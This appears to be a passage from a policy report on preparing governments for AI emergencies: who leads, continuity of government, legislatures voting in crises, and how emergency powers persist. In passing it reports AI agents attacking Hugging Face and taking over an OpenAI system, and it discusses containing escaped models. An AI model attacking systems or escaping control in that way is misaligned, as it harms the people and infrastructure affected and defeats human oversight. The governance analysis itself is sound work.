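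Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios but rarely decided the outcome. The group judged that mobilising institutions could change the course of a crisis in 4% of scenarios, and cutting off deployed models in 32%. In one scenario, about winning the race to build human-level AI, none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. The group suggests that its list may be missing a capability for that scenario, or that emergency response may be the wrong way to address that problem.

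The pilot is too small to rank anything reliably, and the researchers did the rating themselves. The method also does not fully remove likelihood from the ranking. If every scenario counts equally, a collection with more cyberattacks will favour cyber defences, so the choice of scenarios affects the ranking much as assigned probabilities would. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the method does not determine when a government should invest.

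Britain could adopt the approach fairly easily, because its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment already examined all 23 of its general response capabilities. But the country's risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues found that no department was responsible for working out what AI crises would require.

### China's emergency system

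China has added AI to its existing system for handling disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how officials have extended this system to AI. A new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

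In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend what a company should do in each of the four phases. They also recommend automatic monitoring of users' prompts and models' responses.

An early test came in 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails and important data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But the response mostly limited what state bodies could run, which is far easier than finding an escaped model.

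Using an existing system gives China procedures and a division of responsibilities that officials already know, but the technical content is weak. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They propose requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and adopt if-then commitments. This would strengthen the first two phases, but it would not tell officials how to contain a model already out of control. Outsiders also have little information about the risks, since only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations, according to a survey the paper cites.

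### Agreements drafted before an international crisis

An AI crisis that crossed borders would require rival governments to agree quickly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that binding global rules are close to impossible at present but that a crisis could briefly make them possible. It proposes that governments draft agreements now and keep them ready. Each draft would set out the main obligations and the general approach to enforcement, with separate parts that negotiators could add or drop to fit the crisis. Existing institutions would help monitor compliance.

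The Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down industrial gases called hydrofluorocarbons, is a precedent for drafting agreements in advance. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to sign, and they moved relatively quickly once they were. This is good evidence that a draft saves time, but the draft did not create the political will, and governments did not have to decide within hours, as they might in an AI crisis.

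The paper also recommends domestic emergency powers that start automatically when preset conditions occur, with limits set by courts and strict transparency. Starting them automatically would take the decision away from ministers but give great influence to whoever measures the conditions.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare earlier crises to see when cooperation works. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on new rules because the harm was widely shared, the causes were clear, and capable institutions with enough authority already existed. During Covid-19, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and countries competed for vaccines.

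An AI crisis could easily look more like Covid-19. The RAND players began by asking whether China was responsible, and Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agent had attacked it. Joint investigation teams and a private line between Washington and Beijing therefore seem more urgent than treaty text, and the paper supports both in some form. Governments are unlikely to sign even a finished agreement while they are accusing each other of the attack.

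### What happened to the pandemic plans

Britain and the United States had both written and rehearsed pandemic plans before Covid-19. Britain's 2011 strategy assumed the pandemic would be influenza. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic, and its report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had virtually abandoned its strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

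American officials had already faced the same problem. According to an attendee's notes on the One Health Commission website, the White House adviser Amy Pope said that the government had a playbook for flu but that it did not fit Ebola. The 2016 playbook covered any dangerous emerging disease. Politico published it in March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration had not followed it. An official replied that newer policies had replaced it.

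Key federal agencies had also developed a range of joint plans for biological incidents, according to *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. An official facing a new disease therefore had to work out which plan applied, the kind of delay a playbook is supposed to prevent.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also rehearsed a pandemic shortly before COVID-19. Its Crimson Contagion exercises ran from January to August 2019, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists its findings on legal authority, funding and planning first. Participants were also unsure which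 federal agency was responsible for what.

HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. It had little time to act, since the draft report dates from October 2019 and the final one from January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. But officials and experts had warned about poor planning for decades, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The committee's Democratic majority had political reasons to criticise Trump, but a failure lasting decades also reflects on earlier administrations of both parties.

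### Whether exercises improve a response

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both simulated an influenza pandemic and still exposed weaknesses that mattered when a coronavirus arrived instead. Unclear responsibilities and a lack of money or staff would hamper the response to any disease, which supports the case for planning around response capabilities. Neither exercise obliged anyone to fix the weaknesses it exposed. An AI exercise would be more useful if a named official had a budget and a deadline for fixing each one.

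It is harder to show that exercises lead to better responses. The National Academies note that the United States has no standard method for reviewing emergencies and exercises, and that worries about legal liability discourage candid reviews. Researchers therefore struggle to compare responses. Countries that hold frequent exercises may also be richer or better governed, so a good response does not prove that the exercises helped.

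In December 2019, South Korean disease specialists rehearsed a response to an imagined outbreak in which a family brought an unknown coronavirus back from China. Reuters later reported that the testing methods they developed helped the country when its first real case appeared in January. But the specialists had guessed the threat almost exactly, and South Korea had already reformed its system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

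For AI, the evidence so far is mostly what participants said they wanted or found valuable. RAND plans a more informative experiment that gives players the same scenario plus ready-made playbooks or faster ways to trace an attack. Comparing their decisions with those of the first four groups would at least show whether a plan changes what people do. Drills inside AI companies could provide more objective evidence, because observers could time how long engineers take to find and stop every running copy of a model.

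## Who takes charge, and who replaces them

Before a crisis begins, governments can choose a *designated authority*, the office or agency that will lead the response. This can prevent the kind of confusion over responsibilities that the Crimson Contagion exercise exposed. Officials then know whose orders to follow, and the legislature knows whom to question afterwards.

On the morning of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners, but commanders did not pass the authorisation on to the pilots they were directing in armed aircraft over Washington. A second group of armed aircraft was also circling the city, and its pilots did have permission to fire. They had taken off from Andrews air base at the request of the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. The 9/11 Commission found that neither Cheney nor President Bush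 had known about this second group.

### One official, one agency or a committee

A single lead official can decide within minutes, and everyone knows whom to blame if the decision is bad. But one person rarely understands virology, computer networks and the law equally well, and is easier to bribe, threaten or deceive than several people. The response may also stall if the official is ill or unreachable, so the official needs a deputy who already has the same information and legal authority.

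A lead agency has its own staff, budget and powers, but it will tend to treat the crisis as the kind of problem it already handles. The Commerce Department, for instance, used an export control to deal with Fable in June 2026. Career staff can resist an improper order, but a permanent agency has more reason than a temporary appointee to keep new powers.

Like the expert panels that might declare an emergency, committees are slower but harder to abuse. They also bring in departments that would otherwise learn of a decision too late, though members can blame each other for failures. In early 2020 the White House set up a coronavirus task force under the health secretary. Four weeks later it put the vice president in charge of the task force, and three weeks after that it gave the emergency management agency, FEMA, the lead in coordinating the federal response.

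An AI crisis probably needs one official to order urgent measures lasting a few days, an agency with technical staff to carry them out, and a committee to then decide whether they should continue. The committee should include at least one member who does not owe their job to the lead official.

### How Washington divides the work in a cyberattack

The closest working model is Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016. It covers cyber incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, and assigns a lead for each kind of work:

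- The FBI investigates the attackers and tries to stop them.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps victims protect their systems.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles the intelligence.
- The victim manages its own recovery.

A White House group sets policy, and a temporary coordination group brings the agencies together for each major incident. The government formed one in December 2020, after Russian spies broke into federal networks through software from SolarWinds. GAO's 2022 review found that the group improved coordination, though agencies still shared information slowly.

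If officials had applied the directive to the Hugging Face break-in, the FBI would have looked for the attacker and CISA would have helped Hugging Face. Nobody would have been responsible for examining the model or deciding whether it had to stop and when it could run again. OpenAI would also have been both the source of the attack and a victim, since its agents carried out the attack and had earlier taken over one of its own systems. An AI version of the directive would need a fifth kind of work, dealing with the model, and a technical agency to lead it.

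### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October 2026 and named it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Three other officials lead it with him: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, as Ruberry reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

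Trump did not say what powers the task force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). A director of national intelligence coordinates spy agencies and has no general authority to give orders to American companies. If Clayton wanted to stop a model, he would have to persuade the Commerce Department or another agency to use a law it administers. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is concentrating on what current law allows.

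The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and must report within 120 days, by around 12 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It had not yet done so in early December. The report will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how Washington should respond to them (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026). The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

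Michael is already building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late notification, though their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Michael has also vowed to use export controls against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company may therefore hesitate to tell him about a borderline incident. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by having pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them.

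The task force also has conflicting aims. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It is supposed to keep America ahead in AI and prevent overregulation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974 because critics no longer trusted it to do both.

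### A first test, over encryption

The government's division of roles was mildly tested in the week of 30 November. On Monday, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, citing discoveries disclosed to the government by AI companies that affected systems in current use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

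*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. On Saturday, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat. Clayton published his own statement alongside theirs.

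The government took three days to move from mixed messages to a consistent account, even though nobody had to switch anything off. Naming one spokesperson in advance would have helped. The companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", which was sensible because they understood the discoveries best. If one of those companies caused a crisis, the same arrangement would let it influence what the public learned about its mistake.

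### The agencies that test models and protect infrastructure

The Commerce Department's testing centre has the technical knowledge that Clayton's task force needs. The administration renamed the centre, formerly CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence (carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

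A direct line from testers to the White House is reasonable in itself. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends giving the centre at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. But an informal channel leaves no written finding and makes it easier for White House staff to ask for a different answer before anyone outside sees the first one.

Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brought in more agencies. Its section on frontier models gives joint responsibility to the Treasury, which looks after banks; the NSA, which knows foreign hackers and codes; and CISA, which works with the operators of power grids and water systems. They act in consultation with the national cyber director and other White House staff, and none of the three clearly outranks the others. The resulting framework was still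 unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the White House is at the centre of the government's work on AI security, and the division of roles is likely to keep changing. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) ask for clear federal accountability and for safeguards that protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. As of December 2026, a power plant operator under attack by AI agents would probably call CISA, but it is much less clear which agency could tell the agents' developer to stop them.

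### Washington and the states

A governor may learn of an AI emergency before the president does, because California, New York and Illinois require companies to report serious incidents. If California also gets the shutdown power that Governor Newsom's panel proposed, a company could receive conflicting orders. The state might tell it to switch off a model while the Pentagon tells it to keep the model running for a military operation.

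A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one, so the federal government would probably win such a dispute if it could cite a statute. Settling the dispute in court might take days. The administration has been trying to weaken state AI laws since December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge them. State officials who expect a lawsuit may be slower to share what they know.

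Federal officials could not run the whole response even if they controlled the model. States direct most of the police, and they oversee many of the hospitals and local utilities that would deal with the consequences. The Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot force state officers to carry out a federal programme. Governors also command the National Guard unless the president takes it over. While people were still stranded in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the White House spent days trying to persuade Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, to put her Guard troops under a joint command that would also answer to the president, but she refused.

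A written agreement could settle much of this beforehand. For example, a state's shutdown order could stand for 48 hours, and in that time the federal lead would have to confirm it, replace it or explain in writing why the model should run. California would also have to let a named federal official read the confidential reports it receives.

### Plans for keeping a government alive

All these arrangements assume that the people in charge can still do their jobs. *Continuity of government* measures keep lawful government working when its leaders or institutions are disabled. The American system dates mostly from the early Cold War, when planners expected a nuclear attack on Washington. It has two main parts.

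Under a 1947 law, the Speaker of the House is next in line for the presidency after the vice president, followed by the Senate's president pro tempore and then the Cabinet members in a fixed order. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, lets the vice president take over if he and a majority of the Cabinet declare the president unable to serve.

The other part is relocation, for which the government built bunkers for the military at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, for civilian agencies at Mount Weather in Virginia, and for Congress beneath the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia. In a June 1955 exercise, President Eisenhower left Washington with thousands of federal employees and surprised his staff by declaring simulated martial law. In 1958 he secretly chose administrators who would run much of the economy after an attack. Several came from private industry, including Frank Stanton, president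 of the broadcaster CBS, who was to take charge of communications.

Officials first activated the plans during a real attack on 11 September 2001. President Bush flew from Florida to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska, while Cheney worked from a shelter under the White House and helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather. The relocation worked better than the communications. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he could not reach some key officials for a time, and that his line to Cheney's shelter kept cutting out.

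Bush then sent about 100 senior civilian officials, in rotation, to live and work in secret locations in case terrorists destroyed the capital. When *The Washington Post* revealed this in March 2002, some congressional leaders said they had not known about it. The plan was meant to preserve constitutional government, but it provided for only one of the three branches.

Bush replaced the older plans in 2007 with a directive, NSPD-51. It defined a catastrophic emergency to include extraordinary disruption to the economy or government functions, so an AI crisis could qualify even if nobody died. It also made the president the coordinator of all three branches' efforts, based on mutual respect rather than a right to command the other two. Obama replaced it in 2016 with PPD-40, whose text is not public. Trump ordered a review of continuity policy in March 2025, and any new directive could also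 be secret.

### Draft orders that Congress has not seen

Starting under Eisenhower, the planners also wrote *presidential emergency action documents*, which are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as a catastrophe happens. Declassified descriptions of the early ones mention martial law, the detention of people officials considered dangerous, and censorship of news from abroad.

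Much less is known about the modern documents. The Justice Department, which checks that they are lawful, has referred to several dozen of them in budget papers. In 2022 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group in New York, published records of a review under President George W. Bush. The records indicate that officials worked on an order under the Communications Act, so a draft order invoking the Act's emergency powers over communications may already be ready to sign.

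The problem with these drafts is their secrecy. When the Brennan Center published its records, nobody outside the executive branch had seen the modern ones. Congress cannot narrow a statute in response to an interpretation it has never read, and judges would have to wait until a president used an order, then rule on it in the middle of an emergency.

Officials planning in secret have disregarded legal limits before. In 1950 Congress passed a law on detaining suspected spies and saboteurs in wartime that required hearings and other safeguards. In the 1970s a Senate investigation led by Frank Church found that the Justice Department and the FBI had secretly decided to follow their own plan instead, which covered more people and suspended the right to challenge detention in court.

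Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew where the successors would shelter could attack them there. But telling a few members of Congress which statutes a draft order relies on, and what it would allow, would help an enemy very little. Officials are already handling AI with similar secrecy. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

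### What an AI crisis would add

Cold War planners worried that leaders would be dead or out of reach. In an AI crisis, leaders might be alive and in their offices but acting on false information. Succession law does not cover this well, because a president who believes a forged intelligence report still counts as able to serve, so nobody takes over.

Forging orders is already practical. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Someone also impersonated Wiles, to whom the task force now reports. Encryption may not prove who sent an order if AI systems can find weaknesses in it. Presidents already carry a card of codes that identifies them to the officers who handle nuclear orders. The people who could order an AI shutdown, and the companies that would receive the order,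 could use a similar card, printed on paper and replaced regularly. Checking the codes would take a minute or two, a delay justified for an order that disconnects hospitals.

Officials may also depend on the system they are investigating. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that a June 2026 presidential memo told agencies to speed up their adoption of advanced models from several companies and sought to prevent any vendor from cutting the military off. Using several suppliers helps if one model fails, but it helps less if the models share a flaw or an emergency order covers all of them. An agency that uses AI to summarise intelligence should therefore rehearse working without it, with staff who can still write the summaries themselves.

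The people who understand a model best work for the company that built it. The government depended on a company in the same way in 2010, when BP's Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard had legal authority over BP's response, but he could not push the company aside because the government lacked the equipment and skill to replace it. An AI developer's engineers might conceal an error or mistakenly believe that their model is safe. A reserve of outside experts with security clearances, some of whom had already worked with each company's systems, would give the lead official a second opinion. Horizonlaunchpad has announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to bring people into government for this sort of work.

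The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, proposes a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, partly to keep the presidency from losing power to one. A moratorium would reduce the need for continuity plans but not remove it, since other countries or a secret project might ignore the ban.

### Keeping a legislature able to vote

Emergency powers are harder to limit if the legislature cannot meet. The US Constitution requires a majority of each chamber to be present to do business. Most governors can appoint temporary senators, but only an election can fill a seat in the House of Representatives. Under a 2005 law, states must hold special elections within 49 days if the House has more than 100 vacancies. That law would not apply if every member were alive but unable to travel.

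| Option | Example | Weakness in an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Move the whole chamber | The Greenbrier bunker, which Congress gave up after a newspaper exposed it in 1992 | Members must travel while flights and roads may be disrupted |
| Vote remotely | The European Parliament voted by email in 2020 | Attackers could block or forge votes |
| Vote by proxy | The US House, from 2020 to early 2023 | A forged instruction could change a vote |
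| Lower the quorum | A 2005 House rule lets those who can attend proceed after repeated calls fail | Whoever disrupts travel could choose who attends |
| Use a small emergency committee | Germany's Joint Committee of 48; Sweden's War Delegation | A few members are easier to pressure |
| Replace members quickly | A 2024 proposal by Representative Derek Kilmer and others for members to list their own successors | Requires a constitutional amendment, and helps only if seats are vacant |

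Remote voting in a legislature is less vulnerable to tampering than it looks, because the votes are usually public. Members can check how the clerk recorded their votes and object to errors, which voters in a secret ballot cannot do. But an attacker may still be able to stop members from voting.

The German and Swedish committees avoid most of that risk, since a few dozen people can meet in one room. Germany's committee can pass laws but cannot change the constitution. But both committees exist for war. Germany's takes over only when the country is under armed attack or imminent threat of one, so a model that escaped from a German company's computers would not activate it.

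A legislature preparing for an AI crisis could combine two of these options. Members who could not reach the capital would go to the nearest of several fixed sites, such as regional parliament buildings. Officials there who know them could confirm their identity and send their votes by more than one route. If that failed, a committee with members from every large party could approve or end emergency measures for a week or two, until the full chamber met. The legislature should choose the committee's members in advance so that the government cannot pick its own overseers during the crisis.

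## Why emergency powers outlast their emergencies

A legislature that can still meet during a crisis may leave emergency powers in place for decades afterwards. In 1973 the US Senate discovered that Congress had done this and had lost track of how much power it had given away. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, tried to list every power that a president gains during a national emergency. Nobody in the government had such a list. The committee's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973) reports that its staff found 470 provisions of federal law granting these powers, and four declarations of emergency still in force.

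Franklin Roosevelt made the oldest declaration in March 1933, during a run on the banks. Harry Truman made the next in December 1950, during the Korean War. Richard Nixon added one over a postal strike in March 1970 and another over a monetary crisis in August 1971. The postal strike ended within days, but the emergency declaration was still in force three years later. Nixon worded the 1971 declaration so broadly that a president could have used it to activate a large share of the 470 provisions. Together they would have let him seize property, control transport and communications, restrict travel and impose martial law.

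Congress had given presidents these powers by passing laws in the normal way, though often in a great hurry, and the committee did not accuse presidents of usurping them. In 1933 the House passed Roosevelt's banking bill after 38 minutes of debate, with only one copy of the text on the floor. Most of the laws gave Congress no way to review or end the powers. The staff suggested that this was because few legislators had expected the emergencies to last, and the officials who drafted the bills had little interest in limiting themselves.

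Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which cancelled most of the powers that the old declarations had activated and introduced the yearly renewals.

### The Iran emergency

On 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter made the first declaration under the new rules and froze the Iranian government's property. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency every year.

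President Trump renewed the Iran emergency again on 3 November 2026. His notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. President Biden's 2024 notice, reproduced by Iran Watch, gave the same reasons in the same words. The reasons have some basis, because the agreements set up a tribunal in The Hague that still had large claims between the two governments to settle more than forty years later. But settling old claims is very different from responding to the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that Carter declared.

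The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, at least 47 of which were still in force.

### Egypt, 1981 to 2012

Gunmen killed President Anwar Sadat on 6 October 1981, and the Egyptian government declared an emergency the same day. A 1958 law then allowed the police to hold people without charge, the government to censor newspapers and ban gatherings, and special courts to try civilians without an ordinary appeal. Egypt had been under emergency rule from 1967 until May 1980, so the declaration restored these powers after a gap of less than a year and a half.

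The emergency outlasted the presidency of Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak. Parliament, which his party controlled, renewed it, usually for two or three years at a time. Ministers justified the renewals by pointing first to Sadat's killers, then to an Islamist insurgency in the 1990s, and later to international terrorism. Mubarak promised during his 2005 election campaign to replace the emergency with an anti-terrorism law, but parliament renewed it the next year. In 2010 the government renewed it again, promising to use emergency powers only against terrorism and drug trafficking.

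Ending Egypt's state of emergency was one of the main demands of the protesters who forced Mubarak out in February 2011. The generals who took over kept it in place, and widened its use that September after a crowd attacked the Israeli embassy. They let it lapse on 31 May 2012.

### France, 2015 to 2017

Terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. That night President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency under a law that dated from the Algerian war. The government could keep it in force for only 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it lasted nearly two years.

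The police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and officials could confine people to their homes. They carried out more than 4,000 searches and put several hundred people under house arrest, including 24 climate activists shortly before a United Nations summit in Paris. The searches were most effective at the start, when suspects did not expect them. Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, concluded in January 2016 that it had already produced most of its benefit.

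French President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that he would let the country's state of emergency end that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Parliament then voted to extend the state of emergency for another six months.

Emmanuel Macron, who succeeded Hollande, let the emergency end on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier he had signed a bill that wrote modified versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. These let officials set up security zones, close places of worship, confine a suspect to his home town, and search homes with a judge's approval. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them by seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021.

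### Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use troops, suspend seven basic rights and take other necessary measures when public order was in serious danger. In practice, these measures included decrees with the force of law. The parliament, the Reichstag, could cancel any of the president's measures by majority vote. The constitution called for a law to set detailed limits, but the Reichstag never passed one.

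The republic's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 often, against uprisings and during the hyperinflation of 1923. Most of those emergencies ended, and the republic survived them. The decisive change came in July 1930, when President Paul von Hindenburg enacted Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget by decree after the Reichstag had rejected it. When the Reichstag cancelled the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree.

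In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats could have helped vote down later decrees but mostly let them stand because they feared another election or a worse chancellor. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 66. After a fire at the Reichstag building in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree at Adolf Hitler's request that suspended basic rights. It stayed in force until Nazi Germany fell.

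Article 48 was one of several causes of the Weimar Republic's collapse. Germany was in a severe depression, and from July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of seats in the Reichstag, so no democratic coalition could have governed. But when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans had lived under government by decree for two and a half years, and he could use a power that his predecessors had made routine.

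### Renewal by default

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. This *renewal default* (what happens if nobody acts when a period ends) appears strict, but the president can renew an emergency with a one-page notice and no vote in Congress. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* observes that the law's drafters did not expect presidents simply to renew emergencies each year. Emergencies under the main sanctions law, IEEPA, often last nearly a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

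The Brennan Center's dates suggest that renewal has become more automatic. Nine of the 30 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and January 2001 lasted at least 15 years, compared with 12 of the 16 declared between June 2001 and April 2010. The difference is large, though some of it comes from how emergencies are counted, because earlier presidents sometimes ended one emergency and immediately declared another on the same subject.

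In Weimar Germany, by contrast, an emergency decree continued unless a majority of parliament voted against it. Parliament was often too divided to agree on a government, which also made it hard to assemble a majority against a decree.

France had a much stricter rule, requiring a vote for each extension, and its emergency was the shortest of these cases. Its parliament still kept extending the emergency, and the attack in Nice suggests why. A politician who ends an emergency just before an attack can expect to be blamed, even if the powers would not have prevented it. Keeping the emergency going a few months too long carries no comparable risk, because few voters can identify the harm.

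### Officials and companies that benefit

Officials often find uses for an emergency power that have little to do with the emergency. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and 39 government bodies were using them by 1950.

President Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, citing insufficient production. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how agencies have since relied on it to keep coal plants from closing and to shorten environmental reviews of energy and mining projects. Companies whose projects now move faster have a reason to want it renewed. Trump extended the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

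Diamond works for an environmental law centre that opposes the policy, but the contradiction he points out does not depend on his politics. The administration has obstructed wind farms, which a government short of energy would not normally do. He argues that it is using the emergency to avoid asking Congress to change environmental law. If so, an increase in energy supply would not make the administration want to end the emergency.

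### New threats for old powers

Officials can also keep a power by finding a new use for it as the original threat fades. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war against Germany, and Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close American banks. The government later used the act, together with Truman's Korean War emergency declaration, as the legal basis for its embargo on Cuba.

President Bill Clinton declared a second Iran emergency in March 1995 and began by banning Americans from helping to develop Iran's oil fields. The March 2026 renewal notice in the Federal Register refers to missiles and other weapons. The declaration and the renewal both describe the threat broadly, as the actions and policies of the Iranian government, so the threat can last as long as that government does.

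The emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 entered its 25th year of renewals in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In 2017, Trump amended an order under it so that the Air Force, which was short of pilots, could recall retired ones.

In May 2022, a week before Hungary's Covid-19 emergency was due to end, the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine, so ministers kept the power to rule by decree without a break. Parliament had already amended the constitution to allow this. Redefining an emergency is hard to challenge when the new threat is real, as the war was for Hungary and terrorism was for Egypt. Opponents have to argue that the new threat does not justify the old powers, and few politicians want to appear unconcerned about a war.

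### Moving emergency powers into ordinary law

A government under pressure to end an emergency can write the powers it most wants to keep into permanent law. France did so in 2017. Egypt did something similar after a national emergency that ran from 2017 to October 2021. Within a week of its end, parliament approved changes to the terrorism law that gave the president permanent power to impose curfews and similar measures.

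Sometimes a wartime measure outlasts its war because of careless drafting. In 1942, Congress made it a crime to disobey military restrictions in designated zones, and the government used that law in the internment of Japanese Americans. The Senate committee's staff found that legislators had meant the law only for the Second World War but had written it without an end date. Congress repealed it in 1976.

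Putting a power into ordinary law is not always worse than leaving it in an emergency law. France's ordinary law allowed searches only to prevent terrorism and required a judge's approval, and parliament could debate it at greater length. But it also gave officials a power in normal times that France had previously accepted only in an emergency. After the next attack, the government could declare a new emergency and add to the powers it already had.

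### Getting used to it

By 1973, most Americans had spent their whole lives under a declared emergency. The Senate committee's staff thought that few people had objected because most didn't know about it. Most of the powers went unused and so inconvenienced no one.

Officials get used to emergencies too. By Diamond's count, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law in the first year of his second term as any other president since 2000 issued in a whole presidency. The count is rough because it includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency" and misses orders that agencies issued themselves.

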